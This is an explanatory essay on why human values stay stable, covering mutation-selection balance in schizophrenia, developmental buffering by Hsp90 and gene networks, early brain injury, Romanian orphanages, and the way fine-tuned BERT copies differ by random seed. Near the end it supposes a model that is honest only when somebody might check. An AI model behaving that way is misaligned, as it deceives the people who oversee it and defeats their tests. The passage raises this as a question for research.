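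Doi and colleagues had argued in 2009 that common risk variants were very unlikely to exist. If a variant loses copies only because patients have fewer children, the loss per generation is the prevalence of the illness, times the patients' shortfall in children, times the difference between how common the variant is in patients and in others. At balance, new mutations exactly replace this loss. With a prevalence of 1.29%, a shortfall of 65% and the average mutation rate, a variant could be at most 0.18 percentage points more common in patients than in others. Even a comparison of 100,000 patients with 100,000 others would have had almost no chance of finding such a variant.

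Researchers then found hundreds of these variants with fewer patients than that. The calculation was correct, but it assumed that every variant had already reached its balance in a very large population. A variant that multiplies the odds by 1.06 raises a 1% risk to about 1.06%. If patients have 65% fewer children, carriers have about 0.04% fewer children on average. The frequency of such a variant, if it started at 30%, would fall by less than 0.01 percentage points per generation.

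Over short periods, chance affects a variant's frequency much more than selection does. Inheritance is partly luck, so frequencies change randomly from one generation to the next, a process called genetic drift. In a population of 10,000 breeding adults, drift would typically move that variant up or down by about 0.3 percentage points per generation. Selection's cumulative effect would take well over a thousand generations to match that of drift, and many variants would become common by luck in the meantime. Geneticists call this combination of forces mutation-selection-drift.

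The Icelandic results are consistent with this. Mullins and colleagues gave each person a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of gene variants to predict the risk of a disorder. The 1% of Icelanders with the highest scores for schizophrenia had 9.5 times the usual odds of developing it, similar to the effect of a single high-risk copy-number variant (a deletion or duplication of DNA). Carriers of such copy-number variants had fewer children, but among people with no diagnosis, those with the highest polygenic scores had as many children as anyone else.

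In 93,720 people without a psychiatric diagnosis, a doubling of genetic risk for autism was associated with having 0.25 fewer children, and a doubling for ADHD with having 0.15 more. People with a higher genetic risk of ADHD also had their first child earlier. The genetic risk scores for disorders other than schizophrenia explained no more than 0.6% of the variation in who had the disorder, so finding no link between number of children and genetic risk for bipolar disorder or depression is weak evidence that none exists.

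The ADHD result suggests that selection in modern Iceland is slightly reducing self-control, which counts against the view that selection keeps improving it. But a few generations in one wealthy country are a poor guide to the long run.

### The case for hidden benefits

The main alternative to mutation-selection balance is balancing selection, which keeps a harmful variant in the population because it also helps some of its carriers. Klimkeit and Bradshaw (2006), in *Heritable mental disorders*, objected that Keller and Miller had dismissed possible benefits too quickly, and suggested looking for them in patients' relatives. If they were right about schizophrenia, the variants would persist because of their advantages, and removing selection might make some of them rarer.

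The data on Swedish siblings seem to count strongly against this. But Del Giudice (2010) explains in *Reduced Fertility in Patients' Families Is Consistent with the Sexual Selection Model* how family studies could miss a real benefit. He defends the theory that some variants attract partners by making people more creative and expressive. On this theory, the variants help otherwise healthy people but can lead to schizophrenia in those who also carry many harmful mutations or grew up in poor conditions.

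Suppose half of the families with the creative variants are otherwise healthy and average 1.5 times the usual number of children, while the other half are less healthy and average 0.5 times. The overall average is 1.0, so selection is neutral. If schizophrenia is three times as common in the less healthy families, three-quarters of patients will come from them, and a study that starts with patients will find an average of 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1.5, or 0.75. The researchers would wrongly conclude that selection was removing the variants.

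This objection to relying on relatives is sound, and studying people who weren't recruited through a patient avoids the problem. The Icelandic study did this and found no advantage for high schizophrenia scores. Lawn, Sallis and colleagues (*Schizophrenia risk and reproductive success*, 2019) did the same with UK Biobank, a health study of about 500,000 British volunteers. They used 101 variants linked to schizophrenia to estimate the effect of a higher inherited risk. Parents pass on variants largely at random, so upbringing and the effects of illness itself are less likely to bias this method, called Mendelian randomization.

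Among 333,628 people, a doubling of schizophrenia risk was associated with 0.003 more children, with a plausible range from 0.003 fewer to 0.009 more. The theory needs a benefit large enough to offset the children lost through illness. If 1% of people become ill and each has 1.15 fewer children, as in Sweden, doubling everyone's risk would mean about 0.0115 fewer children per person. The best estimate would offset roughly a quarter of that loss, and even the top of the range falls slightly short. The test was sensitive enough to show a clear association between variants linked to more education and having fewer children.

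Lawn and colleagues did find one result that Del Giudice's theory predicts. A doubling of risk was associated with 0.165 more lifetime sexual partners. Before contraception, more partners could have meant more children, at least for men, so modern family sizes might not reflect an advantage that existed for most of human history. Volunteers for a health study may also differ from other people in ways that affect the result.

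DNA records the effects of selection over a much longer time than family registers do. According to Owen, genomic studies show weak purifying selection acting on common schizophrenia variants and little sign that selection favoured them, though he doesn't rule out balancing selection at a few places in the genome. Zug and Uller also prefer mutation-selection-drift as an explanation, because many damaging variants disable genes that work properly only when both copies are intact. *Genomic Variation, Evolvability, and the Paradox of Mental Illness* likewise finds that theories explaining mental disorders as a trade-off for human intelligence or language lack empirical support.

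Zug and Uller propose that human evolution and mental disorder are connected through genes that control development. They think the human face, and probably the brain, evolved partly through reduced activity in some of these genes. Losing one copy of the same genes causes disorders. If so, selection shaped our social and intellectual abilities by adjusting genes that are easy to damage, and has been removing damaged copies ever since. This explanation doesn't require the variants to help anyone alive today. The evidence is better for faces than for brains. Human mental abilities increased during evolution, whereas losing a copy of one of these genes usually reduces them, which complicates the comparison.

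Mutation and drift explain the evidence on schizophrenia better than hidden benefits do. The evidence on depression is less clear. In Sweden, siblings of people with depression had more children, as balancing selection predicts, but something in the homes they grew up in could have led to both the depression and the larger families.

### From disorders to values

People with schizophrenia, autism, anorexia or depression may love their children and keep their promises, so these studies are only indirect evidence about values.

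Selection is weakest against the conditions most closely tied to conduct. Substance abuse reduces the number of children patients have, but their siblings have larger families, which makes up for most of the reduction. People with a higher genetic risk for ADHD, which includes impulsiveness, tend to have more children. Convicted offenders in Sweden also have more children than other people. Gutiérrez and Valdesoiro report that personality disorders bring no clear reproductive disadvantage overall.

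There is little direct evidence about antisocial behaviour. In 1993 the geneticist Han Brunner and his colleagues described a now-famous family in which several men had mild intellectual disability and violent outbursts. Some had committed arson, attempted rape or exposed themselves. A mutation had disabled their gene for monoamine oxidase A (MAOA), an enzyme that breaks down serotonin, dopamine and noradrenaline. The gene is on the X chromosome, so men have only one copy. Women in the family who carried the mutation had a second, working copy and were unaffected.

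The men's condition, now called Brunner syndrome, shows that one broken gene can greatly change how a person treats others. It's much weaker evidence that one gene can remove concern for them. The men's aggression was impulsive, and people with very poor control of their tempers can still regret what they have done. The men's intellectual disability also suggests that the mutation disturbed much more than their social motives.

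Doctors have found only a few other affected families, but the balance of mutation and selection suggests that there are many more. About two-thirds of the copies of a gene on the X chromosome are in women, where a second, working copy usually compensates for a broken one. Even if affected men never had children, a mutation rate of 1 in 100,000 would leave about 1 man in 33,000 with a broken copy. A country with 30 million men and boys would have around 900. Either this gene breaks less often than most, or nearly all the men with a broken copy have no diagnosis. If they have no diagnosis because they behave fairly normally, the mutation's usual effects are milder than those seen in the known families.

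Inbreeding offers a broader test of whether harmful mutations affect personality. When one working copy of a gene is enough, selection acts only against people with two broken copies, so broken copies become much more common before selection removes them as fast as mutation creates them. With *u* = 1 in 100,000 and *s* = 0.5, about 1 person in 110 carries one broken copy, but only 1 in 50,000 has two. For any given gene, a child of first cousins has a 1 in 16 chance of inheriting two copies that come from the same ancestor, which raises the risk of having two broken copies to about 1 in 3,400, or 15 times the usual risk. If mutations of this kind harm personality, people whose parents were more closely related should be less pleasant or less stable on average.

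The geneticist Karin Verweij and her colleagues tested this in 2012, using DNA from more than 8,000 people. Those with more inbreeding in their ancestry had less socially desirable scores on three of four personality dimensions. Common variants explained only about 7% of the differences in personality, while family studies attribute about 30% to genes, so many rare variants could account for the gap. Mutation-selection balance predicts both results. But people whose ancestors married relatives may also have grown up in smaller or more traditional communities, which could have affected their scores, and gene interactions could explain part of the gap. The questionnaires measured traits such as novelty seeking and sensitivity to approval rather than concern for others.

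Even with a reliable count of people who lack concern, we couldn't tell how much selection protects everyone else. The table shows three invented cases in which mutations leave 4 broken copies per 100 people. As before, the mutation rate is 1 in 100,000 and one broken copy is enough to cause the problem.

| Genes that matter | Cost to carriers | Copies per 100 people now | 10 generations after selection stops | 100 generations after |
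|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 4 | 24 | 204 |
| 100 | 5% | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| 20 | 1% | 4 | 4.4 | 8 |

All three cases would fit a trait that affects a few people in a hundred, but losing the filter would be disastrous in the first case and barely noticeable for centuries in the third. Geneticists could tell the cases apart by sequencing callous people and their parents to see how many carriers have a new mutation rather than an inherited one. It should be half of the carriers in the first case, 1 in 20 in the second and 1 in 100 in the third.

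Selection could also protect social motives without acting on callousness. A gene might help build both the circuits that make approval pleasant and those needed for learning to speak. Selection would then remove broken copies because people who can't speak have fewer children, and this would also protect the approval circuits. Such shared genes are likely, given the overlap between the genes behind intellectual disability, autism, ADHD and schizophrenia. But this indirect selection would protect values only against mutations that also do other serious harm.

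## How well development absorbs genetic and environmental disturbance

Every child is born with some new mutations and many older harmful variants that selection has not removed, but most children develop normally. Part of the reason may be canalization, the tendency of development to correct for small faults. The British biologist Conrad Waddington proposed the idea in the 1940s.

If canalization protects the brain circuits behind social motives, a child could carry many harmful genetic variants and still grow up caring about other people. Selection might then seem to add little to the reliability of human values.

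### Waddington's flies

A fruit fly's wing has a small crossvein that connects two longer veins. In *Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character*, Waddington (1953) took a wild stock from Edinburgh in which every fly had this crossvein, and heated the pupae to 40 °C for four hours. About a third of the flies that emerged had a gap in the crossvein or no crossvein at all. He then started two lines and heat-treated every generation of both. He bred one line only from flies that had lost the crossvein after heating, and the other only from flies that had kept it.

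By generation 23, 97% of flies in the first line lost the vein when heated. In the second line, the share fell to 7% by generation 16, then climbed to 27% before falling again, and Waddington couldn't explain the climb. Selection didn't cause all of the change, because in generation 5 he narrowed the treatment to the hours when it worked best. The share of affected flies then jumped from 36% to 62% in the first line and from 18% to 34% in the second.

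From generation 14, a few flies in the first line lacked the vein even though Waddington hadn't heated them. He bred from such flies and produced four strains in which 67–95% of flies lacked the vein at an ordinary 25 °C. A trait that had appeared only in an unusual environment had become hereditary, a change he called genetic assimilation.

Crosses between the strains showed that many genes were involved. Waddington thought the variants had already been in the wild stock, because selection began to work immediately and so many new mutations were unlikely to arise in so few generations. In *A mechanistic basis for genetic assimilation in natural fly populations*, Sabarís, Schuettengruber and colleagues (2025) analysed the flies' DNA and came to the same conclusion about a different trait, extra wing veins.

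So the wild flies had the same wings but different genes for making them. The simplest explanation is a threshold. Suppose each fly's variants add up to a score between 3 and 7, heat adds 4, and a fly loses the vein if the total exceeds 10. Only flies that score above 6 lose it when heated. If the breeder keeps choosing those, later generations might score 8 to 12, and some will lose the vein without heat. The threshold is a simple buffer, since flies that score 3 and 7 look identical at normal temperatures, but it doesn't have to change to explain the result. The experiment is therefore good evidence of hidden variation but weak evidence that selection altered how well development absorbs disturbance.

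### When Hsp90 fails

In 1998 the molecular biologists Suzanne Rutherford and Susan Lindquist identified Hsp90 as a protein that might hide such variation. Proteins are long chains that work only when folded into the right shape, and Hsp90 helps other proteins fold. Many of these proteins carry signals or switch genes on and off, so a shortage of Hsp90 can affect almost any part of the body. Hsp90 makes up about 1% of the protein in human cells, according to *These ‘master’ proteins protect us from deadly mutations* (Ball, 2026).

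Rutherford and Lindquist crossed flies that had a faulty Hsp90 gene with ordinary laboratory flies. Ball reports that about 1.7% of the crossbred flies had defects, including misshapen legs and wings, deformed abdomens and missing eyes. The type of defect depended on the fly's ancestry. The review *Mutational robustness and the role of buffer genes in evolvability* cites eye defects in one strain and wing defects in another, and reports that blocking the Hsp90 protein with a drug also produced defects that differed between strains.

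Rutherford and Lindquist concluded that each strain already carried its own variants and that Hsp90 had been suppressing their effects, because if a lack of Hsp90 simply damaged eyes, every strain should have had eye defects. They called the protein a capacitor, after the electrical component that stores charge, because variants can build up while it works and show their effects together when it fails.

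Other researchers suggested that low Hsp90 might instead cause new mutations by releasing transposons, stretches of DNA that can move around the genome. *Hsp90 depletion goes wild* (2012) argues that this is unlikely to explain the 1998 results, because releasing transposons seems to require a much larger loss of Hsp90 than the halving in those experiments.

*HSP90 Shapes the Consequences of Human Genetic Variation* (Karras, Yi and colleagues, 2017) analysed data from human cells on more than 1,500 disease-causing mutant proteins. Mutations tended to cause milder disease when human HSP90 bound the mutant protein more than it bound the normal one, unless a related protein, HSP70, showed an even larger increase in binding.

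They then studied Fanconi anaemia, a rare inherited disease in which cells repair DNA poorly. Some mutant versions of one repair protein still worked because HSP90 stabilised them. When the researchers blocked HSP90 or warmed the cells to fever temperature, these versions became unstable and the cells became more sensitive to chemicals that damage DNA. The buffer therefore has a limited capacity, which heat can use up. Ball reports that the team has not yet studied whether fevers make any genetic disease worse in patients.

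Cells also have buffers that don't involve folding. *New insights into a hidden process that protects cells from harmful mutations* (Zia, 2026) describes how a cell can compensate for a broken gene by increasing the activity of other genes that do similar work.

### Why hidden variants can be misleading

Hsp90 hides the effects of many genetic variants found in nature, but this doesn't show that it hides the effects of most mutations. Selection can't remove a variant whose effects are hidden, so hidden variants would be more common among natural variants than among new mutations.

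Suppose 100 new mutations arise. Twenty have an effect only when Hsp90 is impaired, and the other 80 only when it is working, perhaps because the mutant protein needs Hsp90 to function. Selection then removes 76 of those 80.

| | Mutations with an effect when Hsp90 works | Mutations with an effect when Hsp90 is impaired |
|---|---|---|
| Before selection | 80 | 20 |
| After selection | 4 | 20 |

Impairing Hsp90 makes individuals more alike if selection has not yet acted on their mutations, but much more varied if it has. A researcher who studied only the survivors of selection would therefore wrongly conclude that Hsp90 protects against most mutations.

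Geiler-Samerotte, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Selection Transforms the Landscape of Genetic Variation Interacting with Hsp90*, tested this in 94 yeast lines descended from a single ancestor. Researchers had put each line through 100 bottlenecks, each time picking one colony at random to continue the line, so selection had very little influence on which mutations survived. After about 2,000 generations, the lines averaged about four single-letter mutations per genome, plus some changes in repetitive DNA.

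The researchers blocked Hsp90 with a drug and compared the cell shapes of yeast lines with new mutations. The lines became significantly more alike on 7 of 29 measures and significantly more varied on none. But in four collections of yeast from breweries and natural habitats, blocking Hsp90 tended to increase the variation. The researchers also tested 78 offspring of a cross between two very different strains. Selection had never acted on the offspring's combinations of genes, and the offspring became more alike, as the lines with new mutations had.

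In all the groups, Hsp90 mostly changed which strains were unusual rather than how much the strains varied. In *Modifiers of the Genotype–Phenotype Map*, Schell, Mullis and Ehrenreich (2016) therefore propose calling it a "global modifier" instead of a buffer. *Gim3 buffers and potentiates de novo mutations that affect fluconazole susceptibility* (2026) describes another yeast gene with mixed effects, which weakens the effects of some new mutations and strengthens those of others.

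These experiments measured yeast cells, so they don't contradict the finding that HSP90 rescues particular human proteins. People carry many damaged genes without obvious harm, but the experiments do undermine the inference that the mind is therefore well buffered. The same pattern would appear in a poorly buffered mind if selection had already removed most of the variants that did obvious harm.

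### How a filter can create a buffer

Before working on the yeast study, Mark Siegal studied a source of buffering that doesn't depend on any special protein. *Waddington's canalization revisited* (Siegal and Bergman, 2002) describes a computer model in which genes switch each other on and off until the pattern of gene activity settles.

Each individual in the model has ten genes, and each gene's activity ranges from −1 (off) to +1 (on). A table of numbers records how strongly the product of each gene turns every other gene, or itself, up or down. At each step of development, every gene adds up these influences:

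new level of gene *i* = *f*(*w*ᵢ₁*s*₁ + *w*ᵢ₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ᵢ₁₀*s*₁₀)

Here *s*₁ is the current level of gene 1, and *w*ᵢ₁ is the effect of gene 1 on gene *i*, which is positive if gene 1 activates gene *i* and negative if gene 1 represses it. The function *f* is an S-shaped curve that pushes the result towards fully on or fully off.

If two genes, A and B, both start on and each activates the other, both stay on and the pattern has settled. If instead A activates B but B represses A, the pattern never settles, because B turns A off, B goes off without A, A comes back on, B follows, and the cycle repeats. In the full model, the settled pattern is the adult, but a network that hasn't settled within 100 steps counts as a failure of development, and the individual is discarded.

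Siegal and Bergman started with 500 copies of one individual whose gene network settled into a stable pattern. In each generation, individuals mated at random, each child inherited each gene's list of inputs from one parent or the other, and about one child in ten had a mutation that replaced one number in those lists. To measure robustness, they changed one number at a time and recorded how far the settled pattern moved.

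When selection favoured a particular pattern, the networks quickly became less sensitive to mutation, as in earlier models. The same thing happened when any stable pattern was acceptable, even as the patterns drifted away from that of the founder. In networks that had 75% of the possible connections, the share of mutations that left development stable rose from 73% to 95% in 400 generations.

Robustness may have evolved because parents with robust networks had more surviving children. Siegal and Bergman removed this advantage by letting every pair keep producing offspring until one offspring settled, and robustness still evolved. A likely explanation is that mutations can reach a network from many directions if it is surrounded by other workable networks, while an isolated one is hard to reach and easy to lose. A population that wanders at random among the workable networks will therefore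 spend most of its time among those that mutations are less likely to break.

In this model, a filter that discards failures, with no preference among the successes, creates a buffer against disturbance. Something similar could have happened in human evolution. Embryos whose gene networks fail to reach a stable state presumably die early, and this alone could have made development more robust, including brain development, without selection ever favouring kindness. The filter would then be partly responsible for the buffer, even though the buffer would keep working for a while if the filter stopped.

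Developmental buffering would protect whatever pattern a lineage happened to have. Robust development could make a lion's urge to kill cubs as dependable as a person's affection for a friend. It can therefore help explain why most people have similar motives, but not why those motives are good.

The model is also greatly simplified. Siegal and Bergman concede that it's hard to think of natural cases where an organism must develop stably but the result doesn't matter. They argue that discarding unstable networks would still add to the effect of selection for a particular result, and would probably work faster.

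Buffering against mutations may also be a by-product of buffering against the environment. *Why and how genetic canalization evolves in gene regulatory networks* (2016) points out that natural selection can easily explain environmental buffering, because every individual faces changes in its surroundings. Siegal and Bergman cite a model of RNA in which selection for shapes that withstood small changes in conditions also made them resistant to mutation. If brains work the same way, selection for brains that developed normally despite fever and hunger could also have helped to protect children from faulty genes.

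### What buffering costs

When a buffer hides harmful variants from selection, they can accumulate, and *HSP90 as an evolutionary capacitor drives adaptive eye size reduction via atonal* (2025) describes how stress may later expose them. We can estimate how much this matters with the earlier example of 1,000 genes. In that example, 1 copy in 100,000 breaks each generation, and people harmed by a broken copy have half as many children as others.

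Without a buffer, there are 4 broken copies per 100 people, and all of them do harm. If a buffer evolves that prevents the harm nine times in ten, a broken copy reduces its carrier's fitness by an average of 5% instead of 50%. Selection then removes these copies only a tenth as fast, so they accumulate until they are ten times as common.

| | Broken copies per 100 people | Copies that do harm per 100 people |
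|---|---|---|
| No buffer | 4 | 4 |
| Buffer has just evolved | 4 | 0.4 |
| Buffer has existed for thousands of years | 40 | 4 |
| Buffer then fails | 40 | 40 |

In the long run, the buffer leaves the harm as large as it was before and makes the population dependent on the buffer. About 95% of the change happens within 60 generations, or 1,500 years, a very short time in human evolution. The numbers are invented, but the long-run result doesn't depend on them, as long as the harm reduces the number of children by the same proportion and the buffer works equally well for everyone.

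The mutation rate and the strength of selection, rather than old buffers, therefore explain why few people suffer from harmful mutations today. Buffers against chance and bad surroundings, however, have a permanent benefit, because injuries and infections aren't inherited and can't accumulate over generations. So if buffering contributes independently to reliable values, we should look for its effect mainly in how children cope with accidents, illness and poor care.

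### Carriers who stay well

Most people who carry a high-risk variant for schizophrenia never develop it. Geneticists call the share of carriers who show a variant's effect its "penetrance". A variant that multiplies the odds of schizophrenia by 10 raises a 1% risk to about 9%. The highest estimate for a copy-number variant is that it multiplies the odds by 81, which would raise the same risk to about 45%.

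The best-studied example is the 22q11.2 deletion, the loss of a stretch of chromosome 22 that usually contains several dozen genes. It often causes heart defects and learning difficulties, and it raises the risk of psychosis. In 2014 an international consortium led by Maude Schneider reported on 1,402 people with the deletion. About 41% of those over 25 had schizophrenia or a related disorder, so more than half had not developed psychosis despite the missing genes. The true rate among people with the deletion may be lower, because people often have a genetic test only after something has gone wrong.

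Volunteers for UK Biobank, the British health study, have the opposite bias, since they tend to be healthier than average. In 2017 Kimberley Kendall and her colleagues compared the test scores of about 152,000 of them. Some carried variants linked to schizophrenia or delayed development but had no such diagnosis, and many of them probably didn't know they had the variants. These carriers generally did worse on tests of memory and reasoning, though the differences were mostly modest.

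Owen thinks humans have probably evolved many mechanisms that limit the harm from disturbances to brain development. The wide range of outcomes makes this plausible, but a threshold would produce the same range. If schizophrenia develops when enough risk factors add up, a deletion would cause it only in people who were already close to the threshold.

There is good evidence that genetic risks add up in this way. In 2020 Robert Davies and his colleagues calculated polygenic scores for people with the 22q11.2 deletion and estimated that the tenth with the highest scores had about a 33% risk of schizophrenia, compared with about 9% for the tenth with the lowest. So some people with the deletion stay well because they have fewer other risk variants, not because their development is better buffered.

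Genetic disorders also test the learning view's prediction that social motives should survive mutations that impair thinking. People with Down syndrome have an extra copy of chromosome 21, which contains more than 200 genes, and usually have an intellectual disability. In experiments where an adult pretends to be hurt, children with Down syndrome typically look concerned and try to help. People with Williams syndrome lack about 26 genes from chromosome 7. Most have a mild or moderate intellectual disability, but they are unusually friendly, even to strangers, and quick to notice when somebody is upset.

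Both conditions severely disturb brain development but leave concern for others largely intact. This is good evidence that such concern doesn't need every part of the brain to develop normally. The concern may survive because the relevant circuits are well buffered, or because few of the affected genes help to build them. Williams syndrome suggests that the circuits can be disturbed, since the gene loss that causes it seems to increase interest in other people. A strong social motive doesn't guarantee a normal social life, though, and many people with the syndrome find it hard to keep friends.

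### Does schizophrenia reflect lost buffering?

John McGrath, Anthony Hannan and Greg Gibson proposed in 2011 that schizophrenia may develop when buffering fails. They suggested that many people carry variants that would do little harm in a well-buffered brain, but that start to matter when a rare mutation, an infection in the womb or some other early disturbance weakens the buffer. The same idea accounts for the misshapen wings in the Hsp90 experiment.

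If this is right, patients should differ from each other more than healthy people do, since each would have a different set of exposed variants. Several brain-scan studies support this. Stefan Brugger and Oliver Howes combined earlier results in 2017 and found that patients varied more than healthy people in the size of several brain regions, but less in the size of the anterior cingulate cortex.

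In 2019 Dag Alnæs and his colleagues found that brain structure varied more among patients with schizophrenia than among healthy people. But in more than 12,000 people from UK Biobank, it did not vary more among those with higher polygenic scores for schizophrenia. The extra variation in patients might therefore come from drugs, the illness itself or a diagnosis that combines several illnesses.

A more direct test is whether risk variants do more harm after an early disturbance. Gianluca Ursini and his colleagues reported in 2018 that the variants most strongly linked to schizophrenia explained over five times as much of the risk in people whose mothers had serious complications in pregnancy or birth as in people whose mothers didn't. We would expect this if the complications had weakened development's ability to buffer the variants' effects. But in a 2022 paper, Evangelos Vassos and his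 colleagues looked for the same interaction in other samples and didn't find it.

Nobody has shown that a particular buffer fails in people who develop schizophrenia. Heat-shock proteins (the family that includes HSP90) would be an obvious place to look, but *Genomic Variation, Evolvability, and the Paradox of Mental Illness* explains that this is difficult because there are more than 100 of them, many exist in several forms, and some are hard to measure. The hypothesis that buffering fails is still worth testing, but the evidence so far fits simple addition of risks about as well.

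Some psychiatrists now use "canalization" in a different sense. In 2023 the neuroscientist Robin Carhart-Harris and his colleagues used it to describe how habits of thought, feeling and behaviour become entrenched, and proposed that this underlies much mental illness. A depressed person who keeps returning to the belief that everything is hopeless would be canalized in this sense. Such entrenchment results from learning and may be harmful, whereas Waddington's canalization keeps a developing body on course towards a normal result. Evidence that psychedelic drugs loosen rigid beliefs, for example, therefore has no bearing on whether the developing brain can absorb a mutation.

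### Chance and identical twins

Chance can also disturb development, independently of genes and surroundings. A growing brain depends on molecules that bump into each other at random and on nerve fibres whose routes vary slightly. Biologists call the resulting differences developmental noise.

*Hsp90 Selectively Modulates Phenotype in Vertebrate Development* (2007) reports that fish embryos treated with a drug that blocks Hsp90 more often had a defect in only one eye. A fish's two eyes have the same genes and nearly the same environment, so a difference between them must come largely from chance. Buffering normally keeps the effects of such accidents small.

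Development doesn't absorb disturbances entirely. In 2013 Julia Freund and her colleagues described 40 genetically identical mice that had lived together in one large, complicated enclosure. Over three months, the mice became steadily more different in how much they explored, and those that explored more actively grew more new brain cells. Small early differences probably led the mice to use the same enclosure differently.

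Danish registers suggest that when one identical twin has schizophrenia, the other has about a 33% chance of having it too. Yet heritability estimated from the same registers is 79%. These figures are compatible because schizophrenia is rare. Most identical twins of patients have a high risk, and near the threshold for illness, fairly small differences in luck or experience can decide who becomes ill.

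In 2005 Essi Viding and her colleagues studied callousness in several thousand pairs of seven-year-old twins in England and Wales, using teachers' ratings of traits such as lack of guilt and lack of concern for others' feelings. For children with extremely high scores, they estimated heritability at 67% and found that growing up in the same home had little effect. Chance, rating errors and experiences the twins didn't share account for the remaining third, roughly.

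Developmental noise is therefore probably not the main reason some children are so callous. But if callousness also has something like a threshold, noise could determine which of two identical twins ends up above it. Like any heritability figure, the 67% can't show how many children would lack concern if development absorbed chance less well.

### Early brain injury

The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, helps people control impulses and weigh the consequences of their actions. Adults who damage its lower middle part often become irresponsible and tactless, but they can usually still explain what is right and wrong. A young child's brain can often reorganise after an injury, so one might expect children to recover better.

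In 1999 Steven Anderson and his colleagues described two young adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. One was run over by a vehicle, and the other had a brain tumour removed. Both recovered well at first, had roughly normal intelligence and grew up in stable, educated families. Yet both later lied and stole, showed little guilt, and neglected their children. Unlike most people injured as adults, they also reasoned about moral problems much as young children do, mainly in terms of avoiding punishment.

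Two patients can't show how often this happens, and researchers heard about them because they behaved badly. A child who recovered fully from the same injury would have had no reason to see a specialist. But Bradley Taber-Thomas and his colleagues reported a similar pattern in a larger group in 2014. People injured in this region during childhood were more willing than others to approve of breaking a rule or hurting somebody for personal gain, while people injured there as adults rejected such actions about as often as healthy people did.

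Language recovers much better. Most children who have a stroke on the left side of the brain around the time of birth learn to speak well, because the right side can take over. If these cases are typical, the brain can usually move language to another area but can seldom do the same for whatever the prefrontal cortex contributes to conscience.

They also suggest that this region helps people acquire moral motives as well as act on them. An adult who had learned to care about rules before the injury keeps some of that learning, but an injured child may never acquire it, even with devoted parents. This is evidence against strong buffering, and it supports the idea that learning is dependable only when the brain circuits responsible for it are intact.

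### Severe deprivation

Buffering against the environment probably works best in the kinds of environment where it evolved. In *How Evolution Learns to Generalise*, Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2015) compare this to over-fitting in machine learning, in which a system fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. In their account, evolution in a fixed environment tends to produce development that reliably repeats whatever worked there, while selection across varied environments that have something in common can produce development that also copes with new environments of the same kind.

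Human children have grown up with many kinds of food, work and family, so we should expect their development to tolerate such differences. But very few can have survived infancy without somebody who regularly held and fed them, so selection has had little opportunity to make development tolerate the absence of any steady caregiver.

Romania's state institutions provided something close to a test of this. When the communist government fell in 1989, they held more than 100,000 children. Babies spent most of the day in cots, and a few overworked staff looked after large groups. Michael Rutter, Edmund Sonuga-Barke and their colleagues followed 165 children whom British families adopted from Romania, most of them from institutions, and compared them with children adopted within Britain.

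Children who had spent less than six months in an institution did about as well as the British adoptees. Those who had stayed longer had more problems with attention and social relationships, and many still had them as young adults, after two decades in ordinary families. About a fifth of the children who stayed longer had no serious problems at any of the ages studied. Early delays in intelligence mostly disappeared by adulthood, which suggests that intelligence is better buffered than social behaviour.

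The most distinctive social problem was indiscriminate friendliness. Some of the children would walk off with a stranger without looking back at their parents. They were interested in other people but didn't form the usual attachments to particular ones. This is a failure of ordinary social development, but it is very different from callousness.

In Bucharest, Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox and Charles Zeanah randomly assigned 136 young children from institutions to foster families or to the care they would otherwise have received. Kathryn Humphreys and her colleagues reported in 2015 that, at about age 12, the children who had started life in institutions had more callous and unemotional traits than children who had always lived with their families. Boys assigned to foster care had fewer of these traits than boys who were not, but girls in the two groups did not clearly differ.

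Because children were assigned to foster families at random, inherited differences are unlikely to explain the result for boys. Better care seems to have restored some of their concern for others. The effect appeared only in boys and the groups were small, so the finding needs to be replicated. Humphreys and her colleagues also found that the foster families' response to a child's distress partly explained the benefit, which suggests that boys may need to be comforted before they learn to care when others are upset.

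## How much trained models vary, and how they respond to disturbance

Researchers can train the same model a hundred times and count how often it turns out badly, which is impossible with a child. They can also train it on a few harmful examples, or change some of its weights, and test whether its behavior changes. If models lack whatever keeps human values steady, small changes like these should often have large effects.

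Each change resembles something that happens to people, but only up to a point.

| Change | Nearest human case | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|
| New seed, same data | Chance differences between identical twins | Many studies repeat only the last stage of training, so the "twins" have already shared most of their education |
| A little harmful data | Bad teaching or bad company | The model trains on nothing else during that time |
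| Random changes to the weights | A mutation or a brain injury | A mutation comes before the brain grows, so development can compensate, but a finished network doesn't regrow |

These tests all measure conduct. A model could pass every one of them without anything like a motive behind its answers.

### Models that differ only by chance

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model that Google had already pretrained. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples, and here it trained the copies to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of their training examples and in the starting weights of a small added part that chose the answer.

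All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new examples of the usual kind, and pairs of copies gave the same answer 93% of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on pairs of sentences that share the same words, but where the first doesn't imply the second. For instance, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On pairs of this type, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would have scored 50%.

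A copy could do well in training by using the shortcut of assuming that one sentence follows from another if all its words appear in the other, so copies that relied on this shortcut scored about the same as copies that used the grammar. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that found the two kinds of copy in separate basins, which are regions of low-error weight settings surrounded by worse ones. Chance had therefore led to different solutions, rather than variations on a single one.

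The same could happen with conduct. A model that is always honest and one that is honest only when somebody might check would score the same on any test where somebody might check. Training determines what a model does in the situations it covers, but much of what the model does in other situations may depend on chance.

BERT is small and old, and larger models seem to depend less on the random seed. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models trained from different seeds gave to each possible next word. Early in training the models quickly became more alike, then diverged sharply, then slowly converged again. Larger models converged faster in this last phase, while the smaller ones never returned to their earlier level of agreement. The models also agreed more on common words,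 and on words like "of" and "the", than on rare words and those that carry most of the meaning. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports that four small models with different seeds developed very similar large-scale internal structure. But similar structure doesn't guarantee similar behavior in rare situations, where McCoy's copies disagreed.

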